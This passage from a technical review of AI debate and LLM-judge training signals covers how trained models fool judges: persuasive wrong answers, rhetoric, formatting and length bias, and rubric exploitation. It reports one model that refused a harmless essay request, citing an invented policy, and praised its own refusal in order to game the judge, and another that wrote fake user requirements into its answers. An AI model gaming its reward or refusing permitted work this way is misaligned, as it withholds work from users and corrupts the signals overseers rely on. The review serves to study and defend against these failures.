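Zhou found a similar limit on programming problems. A small model wrote 16 programs for each problem, and a judge selected the ones it accepted. With a 1.7-billion-parameter judge, the acceptance rate of the selected programs was 59 percentage points higher than their true pass rate. Making that judge commit to its own solution first widened the gap to 64 points, because most of its solutions were wrong. With an 8-billion-parameter judge, committing first narrowed the gap from 38 points to 23, and a judge nearly twice that size did no better.

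*Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (2026) describes a task to write a program that reads durations. The judge's own program wrongly accepted malformed text and scored 0.667 on the hidden checks. The candidates' correctness settled at exactly 0.667 in one run but ended higher in another. On a task the judge had solved correctly, the scores no longer diverged from the truth at all.

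The rule also requires a final answer that a program can match, which a research plan doesn't have. Even in mathematics, the rule can remove the benefit of debate. In the Google DeepMind debate about the product of two sums, the judge never found the true minimum, but it could confirm the critic's objection to the false one. A commit-first judge would have rejected both the false answer and the true one.

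### The judge's skill and its lead over the debater

If hacking depends on how much more skilled the judge is than the model being trained, a designer has to keep upgrading the judge as that model improves. If it depends mainly on the judge's own skill, choosing a good judge at the start helps more. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, tried to separate these two explanations with 12 pairings of a trained model and a judge.

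The trained models had 0.5 or 1.5 billion parameters, and all but one of the judges were at least as large as the model they judged. Each judge read a solution to a grade-school problem and answered yes or no without reasoning first. Wang measured each judge's skill before training by its AUC, the chance that it scores a random right answer above a random wrong one. Random guessing gives 0.5, and these judges ranged from 0.68 to 0.89.

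Judges with a higher AUC ended up less deeply fooled (correlation −0.69, 95% interval −0.94 to −0.14). The correlation with the judge's lead over the trained model was weaker, at −0.30, and could be zero. Twelve pairings are too few to show that skill matters more than the lead. The intervals are also too narrow because the pairings share models.

Two comparisons chosen in advance are evidence against the idea that a judge takes longer to fool when it is larger relative to the model being trained. In one, a judge six times the size of the trained model was substantially fooled after about 26 training steps, while a better judge, only five times the size of its model, lasted about 90.

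Size alone is a poor guide to how easily judges from different model families are fooled. For each judge, Wang calculated how much the false acceptance rate had risen by late in training, as a share of the largest rise possible. With the smaller trained model, that share was 37% for a Qwen judge with 7 billion parameters, 67% for a Llama judge with 8 billion and 85% for an OLMo judge with 7 billion.

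Even the best judge missed simple errors. In one problem, Randy drew 5 pictures, Peter drew 3 more than Randy, and Quincy drew 20 more than Peter. The trained model correctly found 5, 8 and 28, but added them up to 31 instead of 41. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge still scored the solution 0.82 out of 1. In a sample of 220 answers that had fooled the judges, the most common fault was a wrong plan, ahead of bad arithmetic.

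No pairing raised accuracy on new problems by more than four percentage points. Rewarding answers that matched the answer key raised the larger model's accuracy by 5.4 points but did not clearly improve the smaller model's, so the judges do not account for all of the stagnation.

These results provide little evidence about judges weaker than the debater. Wang tested only one judge smaller than the trained model, and that judge solved about as many problems as the model did. The smaller judge also came from a different model family, and the judge it was compared with had already been fooled almost completely. Kenton and colleagues found that weakening their judge sped up hacking, but the change lowered both the judge's absolute skill and its skill relative to the debater.

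### When a critic helps

The judges in both studies worked without a critic. Elasky and colleagues added one and measured whether the judge's verdicts improved. They used 976 programming problems and 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, in which the solver infers a rule from example grids and applies it to a new one. One model proposed an answer, and a critic of the same strength agreed or disagreed and explained why. A weaker model then judged the proposal.

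The judge's score was its macro-F1, which averages how well it identifies right answers and how well it identifies wrong ones. If 60.8% of proposals are right, a judge that accepts every proposal has an accuracy of 60.8% but a macro-F1 of only 0.378. The table compares debate with open consultancy, and its last two columns show how often the judge did its own checking when it reached a correct verdict.

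| Debater and judge | Task | Gain from debate, in points | Checked, consultancy | Checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

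A simpler judge prompt cut the first gain to 7.3 points, so the gains on the three successful pairings range from about 7 to 16. Most of the improvement came from rejecting more wrong answers. With the Gemini models, for example, false acceptances fell from 18.3% of all verdicts to 8.3%.

Elasky and colleagues identify two conditions for a gain. The critic has to classify answers better than the judge does from the answer alone, and the judge has to check the critic's claims instead of accepting them on trust. Both conditions held in the three successful pairings and both failed in the other two, so the experiment cannot show which matters more.

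In one successful debate, the task was to write a program that builds a tree whose subtree sizes add up to a given total. The proposer's program rejected only totals below n, the number of nodes, as too small, but the true minimum is 2n − 1. Without a critic, the judge reran the sample cases and accepted the program. After the critic brought up the minimum, the judge rederived it, built a test case that neither debater had used, and found that the program failed it.

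A gpt-oss judge handled a similar objection differently. The critic pointed out that the proposer's program failed when n was 0. The judge wrote a table of checks that wrongly listed a special rule for that case as part of the program, and it accepted the program with 99% confidence.

The high rates of checking in the table may make the judges look more careful than they are, because Claude Opus, not a person, labelled the transcripts, and the rates cover only correct verdicts. In a later post, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal report that the Qwen3.5-35B judge had a recall of 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when it was wrong. Critics tend to err on harder questions, which explains some of the drop, but they suspect that the judge was largely rubber-stamping the critic. Rubber-stamping does little harm while the critic is honest and usually right,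 but a critic trained to win would exploit it.

The critic in these experiments was untrained and free to agree. One researcher commented on the post that the set-up was closer to an assisted grader than to adversarial debate, and that macro-F1 might favour debate simply because its verdicts are more evenly split. The team replied by recalculating the results with the rate at which the judge accepts right answers minus the rate at which it accepts wrong ones. This difference is also how much a proposer gains by being right. Debate still scored higher on five of eight pairings, which by then included mathematics.

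Rebuttals had no measurable benefit. In the three successful pairings, the judge gave the same verdict after a single critique as after a full debate in 94–99% of cases. With the larger Qwen models, a single critique cost about two cents per problem and a full debate about six.

A stronger judge also reduced the need for a critic. When Elasky and colleagues replaced the Qwen3.5-35B judge with the 122B model, the gain from debate fell from 14.0 points to 3.3. The larger model judged debates about as well as the smaller one, but it was much better at judging without them.

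### The cost of a strict judge

A designer who worries about false acceptances may raise the judge's standard of proof. Elasky and colleagues consider false rejections the less harmful error because they only withhold a reward, but Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, show that false rejections can do more than that.

Yue and Vance trained models to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". An accepted answer earned 1 point, a rejected one 0 and an admission of ignorance 0.5. One judge accepted only answers to which it gave a probability above 0.98. The 750 training questions included 12 about the capitals of former states that the model answered correctly, but the judge rejected 11 of those answers. After training, Llama 3.1 8B refused to name 98% of the former states' capitals it had known, including those of Yugoslavia and the Roman Empire. When the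 researchers blocked the words "I don't know", it correctly named 94% of the capitals it had refused to name.

To confirm the cause, they changed only the 12 verdicts in another run. The refusal rate on new questions about former states was 5% when the grader accepted all 12 answers and 90% when it rejected them all. Overall accuracy and the overall refusal rate did not reveal the loss.

False acceptances did less damage in this experiment. The model memorised the wrongly rewarded answer to a question, but this had little effect on its other answers. Isolated facts may be a special case, though, since the persuasive habits that Kenton and colleagues observed spread easily to new problems. Also, if a debate doesn't let the proposer abstain, the proposer might respond to unfair rejections by changing its answers instead.

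### Picking and prompting a judge

The best way to choose a judge is to test several on answers from the model they will judge. A few hundred proposals with known answers are enough to compare how often each judge accepts right and wrong proposals. The candidates should come from different model families, because Wang's similar-sized judges differed widely. A stronger judge is usually worth having, but it will still have biases. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), the weakest judge reversed 32% of its verdicts when the answers swapped order, and the strongest still reversed 12–15%.

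The critic should classify the same proposals as the judge. If it does no better than the judge, Elasky and colleagues advise against using debate there. The designer should also check cases where the critic is wrong, and plant some false objections if there are too few. A judge that accepts the critic's errors in these cases is unsuitable for training, even if its average performance is good.

Commit-first judging suits questions that have a definite answer and are within the judge's ability to solve. Without an answer key, a designer could have the judge attempt each question several times before it sees the proposal. If the attempts agree, the judge uses its own answer. Otherwise, it turns to the critic's objection. The proposer can't influence which of these applies, but the judge may make the same mistake on every attempt. Nobody has yet tested this combination in training.

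The same idea could apply to objections. In the debate about the product of two sums, the critic claimed that a cubic equation had only one real root. The judge could count the equation's real roots and commit to a number before seeing that claim. This is much easier than solving the whole problem. For code, running the program on the critic's test case is better, and would have settled the gpt-oss debate immediately.

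Instructions need to be tested on the specific judge that will use them. Elasky and colleagues originally instructed the judge to distrust the proposer's defence, trace an example and demand a concrete failing input. Some judges responded by inventing failures. In one debate, both debaters correctly agreed that a program worked, but the judge rejected it for a bug that the program explicitly guarded against. Removing these instructions raised the Qwen3.5-35B judge's macro-F1 by about eight points in consultancy and barely changed it in debate. The same change lowered the gpt-oss judge's score in debate by 5.5 points, partly because more of its verdicts were in an unreadable format.

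More elaborate prompts are unlikely to make a judge reliable on hard cases. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) compared different prompt lengths and levels of reasoning effort on a classification task. Overall accuracy stayed at 96–97%, but accuracy on ambiguous items stayed between about 57% and 70%.

The designer should also check the acceptance threshold before training by sorting the judge's false rejections by topic and type of question. If they cluster in particular topics or types, the designer should lower the threshold or change the judge. During training, sorting the proposer's answers the same way would show whether it has begun to avoid a subject it knows.

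## Using panels of judges and human judges

A debater can learn what a single judge tends to miss, so a designer may want to use several judges or human judges. Panels of AI judges have helped less than theory predicts, because AI judges tend to make the same mistakes. Human judges gained more from reading debates than most AI judges did, but rhetoric can sway them.

### Why several judges should beat one

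The argument for using a panel of judges dates to 1785, when the Marquis de Condorcet calculated how often a majority vote is right. If each judge is right more than half the time and the judges err independently, the majority is right more often than any one of them, because most of the panel is unlikely to be wrong on the same question. For example, if each judge is right 70% of the time, the majority is right 78% of the time on a panel of three and 87% on a panel of seven.

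By the same arithmetic, adding judges makes the verdict worse when each judge is usually wrong. If a misleading argument lowers each judge's accuracy to 40%, a majority of seven is right only 29% of the time.

### How many votes a panel is worth

AI judges that learned from similar text often misread a problem in the same way. Let p now stand for the correlation between any two judges' errors, which is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they always err together. If each judge's error has variance v, the average of n judges has variance v(1 + (n − 1)p)/n. An average of m independent judges would have variance v/m, so the panel is worth

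n / (1 + (n − 1)p)

independent votes. As n grows, this approaches 1/p. If p is 0.5, for example, no panel is worth more than two independent judges. The formula describes averages and is only a rough guide to majority votes.

The July 2026 audit *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* estimated this correlation by asking the same model several times which of two answers was better. On a benchmark of deliberately tricky pairs, the correlation was 0.94–0.97 for Qwen3 judges and 0.66–0.71 for MiniMax judges. Errors are less correlated between different models. *RoPoLL* (Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky, ICML 2026) gives 0.3 to 0.7 as the typical range.

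| Error correlation | Worth of three judges | Worth of seven judges | Limit for any panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 (like repeated Qwen3 votes) | 1.03 | 1.04 | 1.05 |
| 0.68 (like repeated MiniMax votes) | 1.27 | 1.38 | 1.47 |
| 0.50 (typical of different models) | 1.50 | 1.75 | 2 |
| 0 (independent) | 3 | 7 | None |

The smallest Qwen3 judge was right 46.3% of the time with one vote and 48.2% with five. Predictions that assumed independent votes missed the accuracy of such single-judge juries by a median of 7.8 percentage points. Predictions that accounted for the correlation by giving each question its own chance of a correct vote missed by 0.8 points. When the correlation is high, most of these chances are close to 0 or 1, so asking the judge again rarely changes the result. The eight votes that Kenton and colleagues collect in each debate also come from one judge, and may be worth far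 fewer than eight independent votes.

In the audit, judges from different model families were still not independent, and juries that mixed them were less accurate than independent judges of the same quality would have been. The judges all used the same prompt, so giving them different instructions might make them slightly more independent.

*SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) found even less benefit from voting. Voting in three-model juries drawn from its five best small judges added 0.06 percentage points to an accuracy of about 89%. These judges could see the correct answer and only had to compare it with a student's solution, so their task was easier than judging a debate.

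None of these correlations was measured on judges that a debater had trained against. Training against a panel could raise them, because a debater that needs several votes gains most from mistakes that several judges share. The proposer in Zhou's experiments also became better at fooling judges not used in its training.

### When some judges fail completely

A judge can also fail in ways that have little to do with the argument. A program that can't read a judge's output may record a score of zero, and an overly agreeable judge may give everything top marks. Acharya and colleagues tested 13 judges and found unreadable output in 0.6% of cases on one benchmark and 3.4% on another. The smallest judge failed on a third of the second benchmark's multilingual prompts.

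Such failures distort an average however large the panel is. If a tenth of the judges give scores five points too low, the average is half a point too low. RoPoLL replaces the average with the geometric median, the point whose total distance from all the judges' scores is smallest. Scores further from the average pull it harder, but every score pulls equally hard on the geometric median, so a few extreme scores can't move it far.

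When each judge gives a single score, the geometric median is the ordinary median. If three judges score a critique 7, 8 and 0, the average is 5 and the median is 7. The geometric median matters when judges score several qualities at once. Suppose most judges give an answer about 2.5 out of 5 for both clarity and accuracy, and one judge gives it 0 for clarity and 5 for accuracy. That pair of scores is far from the others, so the geometric median gives it little weight.

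To test the method, Acharya and colleagues replaced some of the judges' scores with false ones. When they replaced 30% with random extreme scores, a single judge with 675 billion parameters had 1.31 times the error of a three-judge panel with 38 billion in total. The plain average did better than their method when the errors were ordinary noise around the right score.

Debate judges often give a single yes or no. With an odd number of judges, RoPoLL's median is the same as the majority verdict, so it adds nothing to a majority vote. RoPoLL also needs more than half of the judges to be sound, so a panel of three can tolerate one broken judge but not two. It can't correct a mistake that most of the panel shares. If a false proof persuades five of seven judges, the median accepts the proof even though the other two noticed the error.

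### Whether a jury makes judge hacking harder

Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) make a theoretical case for juries in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols*. According to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, they show that a judge's systematic errors could let a dishonest debater win, and argue that a diverse jury might limit the damage. They focus more on the worst claim a debater can steer the judge towards than on the judge's average accuracy.

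A panel is harder to fool than a single judge if its members have different blind spots. Suppose each judge misses the flaws in 10% of false arguments. If their blind spots are unrelated, only 2.8% of false arguments will fool at least two of three judges, and about 0.3% will fool a majority of seven. But a debater that can try a thousand false arguments on the seven-judge panel can still expect about three to work. If all the judges have the same blind spots, the same 10% will fool a panel of any size.

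The rule for turning votes into a score also matters. If the proposer's score is the fraction of three judges who vote for it, a trick that fools only one judge still scores a third of a point, so training reinforces it. Under a majority rule, the same trick scores nothing unless a second judge also errs.

A majority rule can also separate right answers from wrong ones more sharply. Suppose each judge accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, and the judges err independently. The average share of votes is then 0.9 for right answers and 0.3 for wrong ones, the same 0.6 gap as with one judge. A majority of three accepts 97% of right answers and 22% of wrong ones, which widens the gap to about 0.76. Requiring all three to agree cuts false acceptances to 3% but also rejects 27% of right answers, so the gap is 0.70. If the judges always err together, the gap is 0.6 under all of these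 rules.

A majority rule has the disadvantage of restoring a sharp threshold. In a close debate, one judge's vote can decide the whole reward, and an improvement that persuades only one of three judges may earn nothing.

Agreement among judges can be a warning sign. Dewan's *When Consensus Acquits* is about a human court under political pressure. If someone can force the judges to agree, unanimity becomes evidence that the court has been captured, and the best defence is a rule against convicting on a unanimous vote. An AI panel may agree because a question is easy, so rejecting every unanimous verdict would make no sense. But a designer could send some unanimous acceptances to an outside reviewer, particularly if they become more common on hard questions as training continues.

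### What people gain from reading a debate

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* analysed 507 human judgments about little-known developments in science and technology. The researchers chose participants so that about half began with a false belief about the general topic. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, and each debater spoke three times in at most 100 words. Participants chose between a true and a false statement before and after the debate, and some then discussed it for 3 to 10 minutes in a small group.

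| How people judged | Before | After the debate or consultancy | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% | |
| Alone, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | |
| Discussion with other people | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| Discussion with two AI models | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |
| Majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% | |
| Vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% | |

The gain for people who judged debates alone was statistically significant, but they started below the 50% expected from guessing, so part of it may be a drift back towards chance. With around 90 people in that condition, their final accuracy of 57.6% has a margin of error of about ten points. The result is good evidence that debate can correct mistaken beliefs, but weaker evidence that a lone reader is a reliable judge afterwards.

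The researchers calculated both kinds of vote from answers they had already collected. Individuals in that pool were right 61.3% of the time after the debate. A majority vote added about one percentage point to that, and a weighted vote added about four. A majority vote of three independent judges with the same accuracy would be right about 67% of the time. The weighted vote was almost three points ahead of the majority vote before the debate, and both rose by 19.4 points after it, so most of the improvement came from reading the debate.

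Judges were somewhat more accurate when they were more confident. Keeping only judgments with a stated confidence of at least 75 out of 100 raised accuracy to 74%. Raising the threshold to 85 brought accuracy to 75%, but left only 28% of the judgments. A developer could train only on the confident judgments, though a debater might then learn to make people overconfident.

Discussion after the debate added nothing among people, and the small gain from discussion with AI models was not statistically significant.

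### Judges with strong prior beliefs

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) chose a subject on which people already had firm opinions, COVID-19. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views and 34 sceptics to judge factual claims, such as that homemade cloth masks work less well than surgical ones. GPT-4o played the debaters and consultants, who could cite reference sources and answer the judges' questions.

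Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy lowered it from 61.4% to 60.0%. Among people with mainstream views, final accuracy was 71.1% after debate and 55.9% after consultancy. Among sceptics, it was 69.0% after debate and 64.3% after consultancy, a difference that could be due to chance.

Much of debate's advantage over consultancy came from keeping judges who were already right from switching to a wrong answer. Judges with mainstream views made that switch in 22.9% of consultancy sessions, compared with 8.6% of debates. When a consultant argued for the wrong answer, judges who had started with the right one kept it only 49.3% of the time.

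Debate also left people's confidence better matched to their accuracy than consultancy did. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between confidence and the outcome, where lower is better. The score was 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy. Someone who gives no information by always saying "50% sure" scores 0.25, which is better than people scored after consultancy.

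### Rhetoric and human judges

Liu and colleagues found that speaking order affects human judges, but they designed their detective-story experiment mainly to test rhetoric. They started with one ordinary debate for each of four stories, then rewrote one side's speeches to make 64 manipulated versions. Half helped the side accusing the real culprit and half the side accusing an innocent suspect. Each participant read a single debate.

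The researchers used four strategies: rearranging facts so that early ones would frame the rest (anchoring), adding length and an extra reason, using logical fallacies such as false dilemmas, and phrasing the argument in professional jargon. The debaters still had to use facts from the story.

Together, the strategies moved judgments 8.6 percentage points towards the manipulated side, with a 95% interval from 2.9 to 14.2 points. If a debate would otherwise split its readers evenly, about 59 in 100 would choose that side. The estimates for individual strategies ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for length, but none was statistically significant by itself, so the experiment can't show which strategy works best.

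Liu and colleagues kept a manipulated debate only if it moved at least one of six AI judges towards the manipulated side and none away from it, so the average effect of such rhetoric may be smaller than they measured. Training could make the effect larger, because they told the debaters which strategy to use and did not train them to find the most effective one. However, only one side used the strategy in each debate. In training, both sides could learn it, and some of the effect might cancel out.

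Only 30% of participants correctly identified the manipulated side. Those participants chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else, so noticing the rhetoric may help people resist it. Among participants who explained their decision, those who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, while the others were right 46% of the time. The difference may partly reflect which stories had revealing physical clues, but asking judges to name the evidence behind their verdict is easy enough to try.

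An equally skilled opponent may offset some of a debater's rhetorical power. In the experiments by Khan and colleagues, judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but those debaters could also supply verified quotations from a text the judges couldn't see.

### AI judges reading and discussing debates

The AI judges in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* read debates on the same topics as the human participants. With no instructions about what to believe, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, which was not quite significant, and the small Gemma 3 4B model fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Most of these judges probably already knew many of the answers, so a debate could give them little new information, and some were misled.

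The researchers also told some judges to hold a true or false general belief, which lowered their initial accuracy to about 50%. Debate then significantly helped only two of the five proprietary models. Rahman and colleagues had a better result. Their AI judges that imitated particular people and their beliefs reached 78.5% accuracy after debate, compared with 69.8% for judges without a persona. The two studies used different topics and models, so a designer shouldn't expect personas to help in general.

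Discussion among copies of one model tended to spread the majority's view, whether or not it was right. In panels of three Claude Sonnet 4 judges, a judge in the minority changed its answer 25% of the time during discussion, compared with 8% for a judge in the majority. When the panel had to reach a consensus, the minority gave way 54% of the time. Requiring consensus lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. Accuracy fell even in panels where two of the three began with the true belief, from 92.6% to 81.9%.

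In discussions without forced consensus, judges assigned the true belief also gave up a correct minority answer more often than their opponents gave up a wrong one (25.8% against 17.7%). The pattern reversed in diverse panels, and discussion raised the accuracy of diverse seven-judge panels from 58.3% to 64.3%. These panels varied both the models and the demographic personas, so either could have caused the gain. The researchers did not test independent voting in diverse panels, which might have worked just as well. Increasing the panel from three judges to seven brought no significant gain under any rule they compared.

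Laddha and colleagues tested a format in which three small judge models criticised one another's verdicts for up to five rounds. The format lowered accuracy in every configuration, including one that combined different models.

### Choosing between votes, discussion and people

Before paying for a panel, a designer should measure how often its members make the same mistakes. A few hundred debates with known answers are enough for a first estimate, and they should include persuasive wrong answers from a trained proposer. If the correlation between the judges' errors is 0.95, seven votes cost seven times as much as one and provide almost no extra information, so the money would probably be better spent on a stronger judge. If the correlation is nearer 0.4, three different judges are worth about 1.7 independent ones, and a majority vote may be worth the cost.

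Judges should vote before they see anyone else's verdict, and they should not be forced to agree. Weighting their votes by confidence makes sense only if confident judges are right more often on questions with known answers. Discussion is harder to justify because it has helped AI judges only in diverse panels. A designer who tries it should keep the original votes and compare the panel's results before and after discussion.

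A designer can also leave one judge from a different model family out of both training and the vote, and use it to look for debates that the panel may have misjudged. The debates where it disagrees with the panel are good ones to send to human judges.

People are too slow to judge every debate in a large training run. Sessions in the study by Rahman and colleagues took about 11 minutes each, so 10,000 would take more than 1,800 hours. *AI alignment is a human problem* (Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues) lists limited attention and throughput among the main bottlenecks in human supervision. Human time is therefore better spent on disputed debates, plus a random sample of the others to catch mistakes that all the AI judges share. Several people should judge each of these debates separately, with the speaking order varied between them where the format allows.

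How to combine human judges' verdicts remains an open question. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute, asks whether weighting judgments by confidence, pooling several people's judgments or letting them talk first would improve the training signal. The human experiments described here measured verdicts on fixed debates, and none trained a debater on those verdicts.

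## Grading arguments by points and rubrics

A vote shows which debater won, but not by how much or why. A designer who wants more detail can ask the judge for a mark, a ranking or a score on each of several criteria. These may be the only options for a task such as writing a research plan, where an answer is rarely just right or wrong. But they give debaters new ways to gain points without being right. Most of the evidence comes from models that wrote answers for an AI grader and had no opponent, so it shows which tricks work on graders but not how many a critic would expose.

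### Marks, rankings and tallies

When a judge gives one overall mark, a debater can raise it with anything that improves the judge's general impression, such as headings, a confident tone or a closing paragraph that praises the debater's own argument.

A ranking makes small advantages matter more, because the judge has to prefer one argument even if the two are equally good. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two small GPT judges gave pairs of answers marks that differed on average by only 0.19 and 0.36 points out of 10. The same judges still picked winners when they had to choose, but on questions with almost equal marks they often picked a different winner when asked again. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025), when a model added features that the judge liked but that didn't improve the answer, about 35% of pairwise preferences flipped, compared with 9% of absolute scores. This fits Kenton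 and colleagues' finding that hacking happened faster when their judge compared two solutions.

A judge can also count the points each side wins, which encourages debaters to make as many as possible. Suppose the judge accepts a strong point 90% of the time and a weak one 20% of the time. Ten weak points then earn two points on average, and one strong point earns 0.9. A deduction for failed points can prevent this. If the judge accepts a point with probability q and deducts c for each one it rejects, raising the point gains

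q − (1 − q)c

on average, so c has to exceed q/(1 − q) to make the point unprofitable. For these weak points, that is 0.25. If debaters learn to make weak points sound good enough to succeed half the time, the deduction has to exceed 1.

Debaters can also split one claim into several. *RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a sentence that calls Aaron Kwok a renowned Hong Kong singer and actor with versatile talent. Software that breaks text into separate facts might find seven in that sentence, including that Kwok is a singer, a Hong Kong singer and a renowned Hong Kong singer. A tally would count the same information several times.

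A rubric lists criteria and usually gives each a weight. Unlike a single mark, it shows everyone what earns points, but debaters can imitate its wording. If the rubric rewards "considering counterarguments", a debater can write "One counterargument is" and follow it with a weak one. Rubrics may also leave out how to weigh criteria that conflict. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) points out that if one argument is safer and the other more concise, a judge may settle the trade-off without saying so. The verdict then depends on the judge's own preferences, which debaters can learn. The designer should state the weights or let the judge decline to name a winner.

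### Style and length bias

*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) measured how much presentation affects the verdicts of five AI judges. One set of answer pairs had the same content in plain prose and in markdown, which adds headings, bold type and lists. Another set paired each answer with a version padded with filler to almost three times the length. An unbiased judge should call every pair a tie. The table shows how often each judge preferred the formatted or longer version minus how often it preferred the other, on a scale from −1 to 1.

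| Judge | Preference for formatting | Preference for length |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.72 | 0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| GPT-4o | 0.10 | −0.04 |

Formatting may make answers easier to read, so Soumik asked two people to judge 30 of the pairs. They preferred the formatted version 57% of the time, while every model judge except GPT-4o preferred it 73–97% of the time. Two people are too few for a precise comparison, and the model judges date from 2024 and 2025, so a designer should repeat the test on the intended judge.

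Soumik also compared nine ways of reducing bias. The most successful one combined a five-part rubric, step-by-step reasoning and a second reading with the answers swapped. It raised agreement with human preferences from 58.0% to 69.5% for Claude and from 63.5% to 71.0% for Gemini Flash, but made no significant difference for Gemini Pro or GPT-4o. A rubric alone changed agreement by at most about two percentage points for any judge.

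Methods that made judges agree more with people did not always make them less biased. The combined method increased Claude's preference for formatting from 0.68 to 0.73, while step-by-step reasoning alone reduced it to 0.49. No method reduced the preference for length in every judge. A debater would learn in training to exploit whatever bias remained, so average agreement does not reliably show how hard a judge is to game. It is safer to have a program strip the formatting before the judge reads anything, and to limit length in the rules.

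On a second benchmark, where the worse answer has superficial appeal, having GPT-4o judge each pair in both orders lowered its accuracy from 73.4% to 62.3%. Soumik recorded a tie whenever the two verdicts disagreed, and ties always counted as errors on this benchmark. In training, a tie would give each debater half a point, so judging in both orders would do less harm than this drop suggests. Step-by-step reasoning raised Claude's accuracy on the same benchmark from 74% to 87%.

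Length bias may disappear when the judge has an answer to compare with. Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, had cheap models grade answers to 24 exam questions and found no sign that they favoured longer ones. When Lin removed the rubric's criteria but kept the official answer, the grades did not measurably change. The models were relying almost entirely on the official answer, and judges in a debate usually don't have one.

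### What models learn from these graders

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, treated the 0-to-9 scores given by a strong model, gpt-oss-120b, as ground truth. They trained smaller Qwen3 judges to imitate those scores, then trained other models to earn high scores from the judges.

When the judges gave marks without reasoning first, most models eventually reached the top mark of 9, while the marks gpt-oss-120b gave them fell. Using larger judges only delayed this. When the judges reasoned first, the marks from gpt-oss-120b rose too, but the researchers found that one model was gaming the judges. Asked for an essay on habits that lead to success, it refused, claimed that a platform policy it had made up prohibited the essay, and added a note saying that it had correctly refused. The researchers found the same strategy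 in all 100 outputs they inspected. On a separate creative-writing benchmark with GPT-4.1 as judge, this model scored 89.6%, above Gemini 2.5.

With a prompt rewritten to target the trick, gpt-oss-120b still failed to detect it, so a stronger judge is not always a reliable check on a weaker one.

Giving the judge a rubric for each request did not prevent hacking either. Rubrics written by gpt-oss-120b raised an untrained Qwen3 judge's agreement with that model from 0.42 to 0.61, where 1 is perfect agreement. For a judge that had already learned to imitate gpt-oss-120b's marks, agreement rose only from 0.88 to 0.90. Models trained against the judge with rubrics still earned high marks from it and low marks from gpt-oss-120b.

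When a judge compared pairs of answers, a model learned to write extra requirements into its answer as if the user had stated them. Its own answer met these requirements and the rival's did not, and GPT-4.1 often treated them as genuine. A proposer in a debate could similarly restate the question to suit its answer, although a critic would have good reason to point this out.

Models learn to exploit some of a judge's biases sooner than others. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) added a bonus to a judge's score whenever an answer had a chosen feature. On an instruction-following task, the model began exploiting a bonus for certain words after 116 training steps, one for a particular format after 301 and one for self-praise after 478. It never exploited a bonus for phrases of blessing. Features that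 already appeared in good answers tended to spread sooner, perhaps because training reinforced them along with the good answers. A short trial run could therefore miss a weakness that would show up in a longer one.

Even a careful judge can't make up for what a rubric leaves out, and it is much harder to list every way an answer could mislead than to list what it should contain. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained on medical questions with a strong grader. Three leading AI judges using the rubrics preferred the model's answers from after training on 85.8% of questions. Without the rubrics, the same judges preferred its answers from before training on 78.4%. Training had made the answers more complete but longer, less relevant and less accurate. In a sample of these rubrics, about 90% of the weight was for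 including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% was for avoiding errors or other faults.

With a cheaper grader, the model also gained points it had not earned. By the end of training on medical questions, all three reference judges rejected about 65% of the criteria that the grader had newly accepted. The grader's most common error was accepting a criterion with two requirements when the answer met only one. Checking each requirement separately should help, but awarding separate points for each causes another problem.

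### A wrong argument that outscores a right one

Suppose a judge uses a 100-point rubric to grade two solutions to the problem about the smallest product of two sums. The first has the wrong answer but is presented excellently, and the second has the right answer but terse, untidy working.

| Criterion | Available | Wrong answer, polished | Right answer, untidy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct conclusion | 30 | 0 | 30 |
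| Reasons for each step | 25 | 22 | 12 |
| Response to objections | 20 | 18 | 8 |
| Organisation | 15 | 15 | 6 |
| Precise language | 10 | 9 | 4 |
| Total | 100 | 64 | 60 |
| Total with correctness as a gate | 100 | 0 | 60 |

The judge correctly gives the wrong answer no points for its conclusion, but that answer still wins by four points because of the other criteria. If a wrong conclusion instead makes the whole score zero, the other criteria only rank the solutions that reach the right conclusion.

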